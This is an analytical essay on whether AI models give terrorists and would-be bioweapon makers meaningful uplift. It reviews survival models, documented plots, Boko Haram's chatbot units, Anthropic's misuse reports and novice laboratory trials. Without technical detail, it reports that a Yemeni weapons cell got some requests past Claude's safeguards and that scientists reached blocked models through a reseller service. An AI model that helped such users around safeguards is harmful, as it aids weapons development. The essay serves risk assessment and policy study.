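Surveillance might even create more attackers. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises many members of the apocalyptic residual, so the group is not fixed. His main illustration is weak evidence, because it is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The decline in Italian anarchист attacks under a more tolerant government is better evidence. If a surveillance system tripled the number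 of attackers but stopped 90% of them, the number who succeeded would fall by only 70%.

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before they are developed, to show which lines of research lead to dangerous ones. Making such a map would require predicting inventions, which people have rarely done well, and a detailed map could also guide attackers.

Bostrom declines to say whether surveillance would be worthwhile overall, and his defenders complain that critics treat his analysis as a recommendation. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. But he also argues that society might have to build the full surveillance system in advance, because a catastrophe could come with only hours or days of warning. He admits that keeping the system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

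Writers disagree about whether surveillance is necessary. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat an engineered disease. A commenter in the same discussion replies that a black ball is by definition something that devastates civilisation by default, so Bostrom has already assumed that such protections fail. The commenter is right, but this definition makes the hypothesis less informative about any real technology. Whether a particular disease is a black ball depends on how good the vaccines, masks and ventilation are, and people can improve all of these without surveillance.

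### Sotos's formula

The physician John Sotos put a similar worry into a formula. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018), he tries to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, and proposes that they may destroy themselves with biotechnology before they can spread between the stars. E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. One actor holds back for a year with probability 1 − P, so the probability that all of them hold back for y years is:

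*chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)*

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, the point by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended. When P is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P, so the result simplifies to:

*median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years*

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. The table applies the formula to 179,765 people and to a hundred times as many, to illustrate what could happen if AI spread the ability widely.

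| Chance per actor per year (P) | Median survival with 179,765 actors | Median survival with 18 million actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 5 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 39 years |

An even chance of survival is a low standard. The risk reaches 5% after about a fourteenth of the median time. That is three years in the first row of the smaller group and just under 300 years in the last.

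These figures are not forecasts. Writing five papers on genetics does not show that someone could end civilisation, and many authors contribute statistics or patients rather than laboratory work. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and he assumes that a dangerous technique exists which nobody has yet described. Righetti's estimate of the number of capable people is about half as large, but it concerns an epidemic that might kill 0.03% of the world's population. AI could also make a count of authors too low, by helping people who have never published anything.

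The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Aum's biological attacks all failed. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the 39 years would become 3,900.

Treating the actors as independent is doubtful too. Successful hijackings prompted imitations, and a war or a new ideology could make many people more willing at once. Suppose P is the same for everybody and is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance that civilisation survives a century with 179,765 actors is then about 57%, but putting the average of the two values into the formula gives only 40%. The formula can therefore exaggerate the danger when its user is unsure about P.

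Finally, the model assumes that E and P stay constant. Sotos says defences would lower E, but he doubts that they would remove the risk for good. Each new method of attack might need its own defence, and people would have to detect the attack and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute the remedy in time. He is right that the risk could persist even if society eventually closed every gap. But it would stay constant over thousands of years only if attackers kept finding new methods as fast as defenders dealt with the old ones.

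Small trends make a large difference over such periods. Under Sotos's formula for a growing E, an increase of 2% a year shortens the 39 years to 29 and the 3,900 years to about 220. A decline has an equally large effect in the other direction. In the 39-year case, the risk starts at about 1.8% a year. If it fell by 2% of its value every year, civilisation would have about a 41% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

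Despite all these objections, the expected number of successful attacks is still the product of the first three factors behind realised harm: the number of people able to attack, the share who try and the share of attempts that succeed. This is true even if attackers imitate one another, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. It also applies to disasters much smaller than the end of civilisation. If the number of capable people grows tenfold, the share who try or the chance of success must fall to a tenth to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same.

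Few security measures have achieved reductions that large. The measures introduced in early 1973 cut hijacking attempts from American airports by about 80%, enough to offset a fivefold increase in capable people. Preventing half to two thirds of attacks, as police in the West may do, offsets a twofold to threefold increase. Offsetting a hundredfold increase would require new measures that prevent 99 of every 100 attacks that would succeed today.

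## What have terrorists gained from AI so far?

Nobody has yet observed a hundredfold increase in the number of people able to carry out a deadly attack. But there is now some evidence of how terrorists have used chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It comes mainly from criminal cases, interviews with former members of one armed group, and an AI company's investigations of its own users.

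### Plots in Europe and North America

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its analysis, *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), examines twelve chatbot-assisted violent plots and excludes the use of AI for propaganda. It opens with a recent arrest in Montreal, where police allege that a teenager used AI to plan a school attack.

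In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) use their own database to report a notable rise in terrorist plots and attacks involving AI. Plotters used AI to learn about topics ranging from avoiding detection to explosives, to create images of the attacks they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation with it.

*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells 2025) lists three very different cases from the first half of 2025, though Wells doubts that all of them count as terrorism. A 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, had used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. A person who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas had used AI in planning it. In New York, a person arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks claimed to have "used AI" to help make the device.

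Some of the plotters who used AI went on to kill people. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research explosives before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). The cell might have built the same bomb using other sources, so the finding does not establish that ChatGPT's answers made a difference.

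Eleven known plots is also fewer than ordinary chatbot use would predict. By the rough estimate given earlier, there are about 160 terrorist plots a year in the West, or nearly 300 in the 22 months to October 2026. If one plotter in ten used a chatbot simply because one person in ten does, about thirty of those plots would have involved one. The comparison is loose, since ICCT also counts extremist plots that a terrorism database might leave out. But it suggests that most use goes unreported, and that the known cases could easily reflect ordinary habits rather than a new tactic.

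### Boko Haram's AI units

The evidence of organised use is much stronger and comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency that has split into two rival factions. She published the results in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026), which takes its title from a former commander's words.

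Both factions had set up specialist AI units, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The units put questions to commercial chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed paid subscriptions with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Foreign operatives came to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Lower-ranking members generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions to superiors. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) adds that leaders limited access to keep oversight.

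Boko Haram factions used AI to plan attacks, get help with weapons and explosives, keep their operations secure, and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Former members thought it had helped. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes one of them as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Others said that their bombs had become more powerful. The gain one member described was losing fewer fighters, rather than killing more people. He recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said that AI had taught the group that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

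These are recollections, and people may credit a new tool with improvements that had other causes, such as a bomb-maker having more practice or better materials. The foreign trainers make it even harder to isolate the effect of AI, because someone who came to teach commanders about chatbots could have taught them about explosives on the same visit. Juelich thinks AI skills reached the group by the same routes that had long brought it weapons skills, battlefield tactics and knowledge of drones.

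Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her evidence that the units existed is more convincing, because former members of the two rival factions gave similar accounts even though the factions got their training through different contacts.

The accounts are also somewhat old. Juelich (2026) conducted the interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* in summer 2025 and early 2026, and the foreign operatives' training sessions took place between 2023 and 2025. Most of what she heard therefore concerns models that developers have since replaced, and it gives little evidence of what the factions could do with current models or whether current safeguards would stop them.

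Boko Haram had fighters, explosives and years of experience before it used chatbots, so its gains are a poor guide to what a lone actor could gain. But the AI units could ease the problem Islamic State had in Mosul when its bomb engineers died, because a group that gets part of its technical advice from software can replace a dead adviser more easily. HSToday similarly argues that the units make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. The software can't replace the practical experience of someone who has built many bombs, though, and a company can close the group's account in less time than an army would need to find an engineer.

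The Cambridge study, as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, describes the group's use of AI as conventional. Some former members nevertheless said in interviews that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, though that is far short of starting a programme like Aum's. Armed groups in conflict zones have so far caused no catastrophe because they lacked either the skill or the interest. If more of them become interested, society will depend more on their lack of skill.

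### Weapons developers who already had the hardware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides cyber and biological cases, it describes six involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic attributes none of them to a named terrorist group, and the Chinese users appear to have worked for or with China's defence establishment. Two of the six cases concerned procurement and intelligence gathering rather than weapons design.

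The case in Yemen is the most relevant to armed groups. A cell in the north of the country was working on several weapons, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

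The region already had missile expertise. The Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen, was firing ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia years before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic does not say whom the cell worked for, but its members were clearly not novices.

One of the Russian cases involved a smaller team, whose members Anthropic thinks were probably freelancers rather than part of the state, although they claimed to have state funding. In mid-May 2026 they started work on software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without human approval. By the time Anthropic reported on them in September, they had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards.

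Both cases support the idea that software can replace some of an attacker's helpers. A few people delegated programming that would otherwise have needed more engineers, each of whom could have refused to help or revealed the plan. But in all the weapons-development cases, the users already had expertise and access to hardware. Claude did the computer work, but the cell in Yemen still had to build and fly the rocket.

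Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not indicate how common such misuse is. The company also sees only what people do with its own models. It could read the Yemeni cell's questions about the failed test, but had a limited view of the wider weapons programme.

### Was adoption really slow?

In September 2025 Wells described terrorists' use of AI as "largely ad hoc and experimental". Islamic State's branch in Central and South Asia drew attention with AI-generated news bulletins in 2024, but these did not become routine. Between January and May 2025, only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities contained AI-generated content.

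Wells contrasts this with organised crime, which quickly adopted AI for fraud, fake identity documents and computer intrusion. He considers several explanations, including that some terrorists may object to AI on ideological grounds and that ageing or hierarchical groups may not see the opportunity. Another likely reason is that a fraudster can commit the whole crime through a computer and soon finds out whether a new tool brings in more money, while a bomber gets few chances to learn from results.

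The Cambridge study considerably weakens the claim that adoption was slow. Former members described training sessions from 2023 onwards, two years before Wells wrote, so he was describing only the cases that had become public. Boko Haram's factions took up AI even though they operate in one of the regions worst affected by terrorism, where Wells suggested groups might be content with their existing methods. Hierarchy did not hold them back, since their leaders chose the operators, paid for the accounts and arranged the training. Poor internet access matters less when a few people with laptops can answer questions for everyone else, and religious objections to taking advice from a machine do not seem to have stopped the factions.

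More importantly, Wells found no public case in which AI had given terrorists a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means, and Juelich does not claim to have found one. The two disagree about how widely and systematically terrorists use AI, but not necessarily about how much more damage it lets them do.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with extremists relying mostly on commercial and open-source tools. This fits what Cronin found about older technologies. A chatbot is cheap, accessible and simple to use, so it meets most of her criteria for a tool that terrorists will adopt. But it only provides advice, and the weapon itself has to meet the same criteria, so a terrorist with very good advice may still choose a car.

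Past predictions are another reason for caution. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, yet investigators have not confidently attributed a single destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation. Broekaert and Clarke warn against assuming that tactics made possible by a new technology will transform terrorism, an assumption they consider natural in a field that grew rapidly after 11 September 2001.

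These arguments explain the past four years much better than they predict the next four. The sceptics inferred AI's limits partly from what people had done with early models, which often made mistakes and could not carry out long tasks alone. The Russian drone team delegated far more work to AI in 2026 than anyone could have delegated to the chatbots of 2023. If terrorists were limited by what the models could do, that limit has already eased, but much less has changed if they were limited by materials, practice and motive.

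### Use is not uplift

All this evidence is about how terrorists have used AI. To measure uplift, researchers would also need to know what the same people would have done without AI, and nobody can observe that for an attack that took place.

Suppose 100 plotters ask a chatbot for help. Without it, seventy would have found the same information with a search engine, perhaps a few days later, twenty would have attacked with a simpler weapon, and ten would have given up. A journalist could truthfully report that AI featured in 100 plots, but AI would have added only ten of them.

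Chatbot advice to the twenty who changed weapons could increase the harm from some plots and reduce it in others. Someone encouraged to attempt more than they can manage may build a bomb that does not work and kill fewer people than they would have with a car. Chatbots also make errors that a novice can't spot, and a mistake about explosives can kill the person building the bomb.

Counting known cases can also understate how much AI has helped attackers. Police may never learn that an attacker used AI, particularly if the attacker dies or deletes the conversations. AI may still have helped the seventy plotters who would have managed without it, because a plot that takes a few days less gives relatives less time to notice and call the police.

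Better evidence would come from the chatbot conversations. If a plotter had failed to solve a problem for months, then solved it soon after asking a chatbot, that would be a good sign that the chatbot had helped. An answer that repeated the first page of a web search would suggest that AI made little difference. The New York suspect's statement about having used AI is not enough to tell which of these happened. Interviewers could learn more by asking former fighters what they had tried before using the chatbot than by asking whether it had helped.

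Tests of chatbots measure how readily they assist someone who asks, not what terrorists have gained from them. Independent tests in 2026 found their safeguards uneven, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (from the US government's audit office), ASIS International, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Weak safeguards could let chatbots help terrorists, but a plan that looks viable to an investigator is still far from an attack. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for example, had plans and a budget for their biological programme, which never produced one.

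### Larger, more frequent or only easier to prepare?

There is no public evidence that AI has made terrorist attacks larger. The deadliest attacks in the West in 2025 were the truck attack in New Orleans and the shooting at Bondi Beach, and neither required hard-to-find technical knowledge. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025. Lone actors or small cells were behind most of the attacks and plots, and they used relatively simple methods.

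Attacks have not clearly become more frequent either. The Institute for Economics and Peace counted 53 in the West in 2025, less than a third of the number in 2017. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and concluded that the threat was persistent "rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports came out in 2025, too early to cover the newest models.

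The totals are also too small to reveal a modest effect. If attacks in the West happened independently at a constant average of 53 a year, the yearly total would usually vary by chance between about 39 and 67. ICCT's eleven plots amount to six a year. Even if all of them had led to attacks that would not have happened without AI, the increase could easily have gone unnoticed. Attacks might also have fallen faster without AI. So the figures rule out a large increase in the number of attacks, such as a doubling, but they are compatible with AI causing several attacks a year.

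There is a better case that attacks have become easier to prepare. Plotters in several countries consulted chatbots, and an insurgent group thought them useful enough to pay for subscriptions and train people to use them, which suggests that the tools helped. The likely gains are saved time, convenience and fewer avoidable mistakes, which would let attackers do the same harm with less effort. That would shift the offence-defence balance towards the attacker even if the death toll stayed the same, unless defenders' work also became easier.

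It is hard to say how much time AI saves attackers, because the time between their first contact with extremist material and an attack was already shrinking before chatbots existed. AI may only be continuing a trend that websites and messaging apps began.

### The records that plotters leave

Conversations with chatbots can also help the police and prosecutors. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. Prosecutors later used the messages in court, where they showed his intent far more clearly than a list of searches would have. The messages did not prevent the attempt, which ended when officers stopped him inside the grounds.

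Wells expects AI to appear more often in counter-terrorism investigations and prosecutions simply because more people are using it. Courts will therefore see more chat logs even if AI makes no one more capable, and researchers who count such cases will need to allow for this.

AI companies can sometimes detect a plot before it becomes an attack. Investigators have usually had to reconstruct foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic found the one in Yemen by looking at how its own product was being used. It banned the accounts and shared information with partners in government and industry. Boko Haram's AI units are exposed to similar detection. The group's leaders kept control of the tools by sending its questions through a few trusted operators, but this also concentrated its technical problems and payment records in a small number of accounts.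 Shapiro described this trade-off between control and secrecy in covert groups before chatbots existed.

However, a company can suddenly lose sight of what its users are doing. By the time Anthropic banned the cell in Yemen, its members had built simulation software that worked offline, without Claude. Users can also switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. No company then has a record of what they ask, though the police may still find one if they seize the computer.

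## Has AI lowered the skill barrier to biological weapons?

Good advice could help an attacker much more with a virus than with a car, where it makes little difference. A contagious agent can harm far more people than its maker could reach in any other way, and lack of practical skill has been one of the main obstacles to biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo lacked the right experience, but the sender of the anthrax letters had it, if the FBI identified the right person.

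The size of any uplift from AI matters as much as whether there is any. In Righetti's figures, lack of laboratory skill cuts the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic by a factor of at least five. An AI that fully taught the skill would undo that reduction, but one that made novices 40% more likely to succeed would undo very little of it.

Researchers have looked for uplift, the added ability that AI gives a person, using knowledge tests, planning exercises, and trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work. These methods can produce very different results for the same person, who may pass a knowledge test and write a sensible plan but fail at the laboratory work.

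### Knowledge tests

AI first did well on theory. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

A model's own score doesn't measure how much it can help a novice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted using the internet but no AI.

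This effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But a ratio doesn't show how many answers were right, since a rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold gains. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. These novices may have asked poor questions, or rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it.

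RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes further, concluding that AI models from 2024 could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Researchers at the think tank asked three such models for help recreating a virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. No novice tried to follow it, so the study is good evidence about the instructions but not about what a beginner would do with them.

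AI may also make specialist software easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are models that can operate other programs. The agents could begin to work with biological design tools that usually require expertise. The researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can use these tools to design anything.

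### Planning exercises

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest planning exercise, in which Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, and the others had only an ordinary search engine. A panel of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

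In the biological part of the test, 49 people planned with AI from the start and 90 planned without it. Half of those 90 then revised their plans with AI on a second day. Amazon found no material uplift in biology but did find some for radiological weapons, so it retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test. In the repeat test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people started with AI and when they added it later. A model that greatly helped beginners write a plan from scratch but did little to improve a finished one would not have met this definition. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, consistent benefit than against a smaller or less consistent one.

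The experts' absolute scores are also hard to interpret because they were guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no ethical study could check them. The lowest of the experts' average estimates gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, defined in this exercise as at least 100. That figure would be alarming if taken literally, since the plans were for a barely trained person working alone with $7,500.

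Earlier planning trials were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND trial that compared 15 teams, used models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, it could have detected only a very large effect.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a narrower test. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help only from either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Examiners checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. Reflection warns that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

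Comparing a new model with an existing one helps a company decide whether releasing the new one would add to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much help either model gives beyond what a search engine provides. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one that no single test would show.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

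*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on what it describes as the largest and longest trial of its kind. Righetti was a senior author. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught the participants safety but not technique, and other staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

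The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

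The people with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. Among them, 69% successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

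Even modest gains could matter if they multiplied across stages. In a five-stage project, making each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make the whole project more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial shows little sign of this, however. In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was about 1.3-fold, again with a range that includes no effect.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because movements are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

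Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
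| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, possibly because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was at first. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found the same ranking in more than three quarters of their random resamples.

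The forecasters had put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage at 0.3%. After learning the result, they lowered it only slightly, to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, their estimate would be 0.7%. The estimate may rise so little despite the fivefold gain in success partly because it includes laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices.

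### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects society, while others thought the models of 2025 just weren't good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in collaboration with RAND, examines the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why.

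The reanalysis focused on assembling DNA, the one task that people with AI completed less often than people without it. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt. Only 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

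This lowers the estimate of how hard the practical work was. Of the people who had chosen correctly, 41% succeeded on the new count, up from about one in five on the original count. If the other 31 had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who notice an AI's mistakes may also be better in the laboratory.

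Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. Part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was due to wrong information, which an AI company can correct much more easily. But lack of skill was still an obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method failed, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

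The evidence suggests that AI has removed much of the knowledge barrier for beginners and some of the practical barrier, though nobody has measured how much with current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

### "Can no longer be ruled out"

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls this a precaution. The model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

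That is a much weaker claim than saying the model was dangerous. The laboratory trial illustrates the difference, since it did not establish that AI helps novices finish the core tasks but also did not rule out that AI more than doubles their chances. People who accept all of the trial's results could still disagree about whether to switch on the safeguards, depending on whether they want proof of danger before acting or proof of safety before leaving the safeguards off.

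Anthropic has since taken a firmer position and now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would treat its model Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. By September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had actually reached the lower threshold, rather than only treating it as if it had, and that it still fell short of the higher one, with some uncertainty.

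In sixteen months, the company went from being unable to rule out the danger to judging that the capability was there. That judgment is about what a model without safeguards could do for a novice, and no published laboratory trial of a model this recent supports or contradicts it. The company restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and keeps biological safeguards on the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1.

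The higher threshold is harder for outsiders to assess. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as its reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for this threshold in May 2026. Evaluations that depend on scarce experts are slow to repeat, which is a problem when a new model arrives every month or two.

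### Anthropic's five biological cases

The Anthropic misuse report that describes the weapons cell in Yemen also describes five biological cases. The users were working scientists, several of them connected to state research programmes, so the cases show what trained people ask for but are not evidence that AI has turned novices into weapon-makers.

In the first case, Anthropic's automatic filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the requests to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

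In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, someone used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, for a study of how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The fourth and fifth cases involved work on venoms and toxins that had largely medical aims but could also be used for harm. The filters mostly allowed that work too, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe.

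Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from highly technical research of this kind, and it does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Work on how a virus adapts to mammals could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. In a separate post, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

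The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) refers to "possible biological weapons development", and readers could easily overlook "possible". Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

The five cases warrant caution. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the research was as worrying as it sounds. Anthropic also selected the cases, and they support its preferred policy of offering advanced biological help only to vetted users and keeping records of what users do. The policy may well be right, but an assessment by an independent expert with access to the conversations would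 be more convincing.

Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because users in a country that Anthropic does not serve must do so to use Claude at all, whether they are studying a vaccine or a weapon. The fifth case is more suspicious, because the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. Even that could reflect a habit of secrecy in a national programme rather than bad intent.

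Despite these doubts, the cases suggest that trained scientists find AI useful enough to go to some trouble to get it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The virologist who ran Aum's work on bacteria had such a gap. Someone like him is already used to laboratory work and can recognise a bad answer, so he might gain more from AI than the students in Massachusetts did.

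People with laboratory experience are far fewer than novices, but they start much closer to success. OpenAI also had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism. This is another reason to think AI can help such people.

### What nobody has tested

Some differences between attackers and the volunteers in an eight-week trial make its results too reassuring. The participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after August, whereas Aum worked on biological weapons for years. But more time would also help people without AI, so it would raise the danger without necessarily increasing the uplift from AI.

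Average performance may also be the wrong measure, because an attack needs only one person or team to succeed, and a group that wanted a weapon would look for its most capable member. Nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, and more than half of those nine did it without AI. The skill barrier for these tasks was already lower than many people might assume.

Other differences make the trial look too alarming. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and tested each stage separately. Nobody had to combine the stages or hide what they were doing. Even someone who completed the whole project would have only a laboratory sample, not a weapon. No ethical trial can test whether people could turn a sample into a weapon, so that will have to be judged from history and expert opinion.

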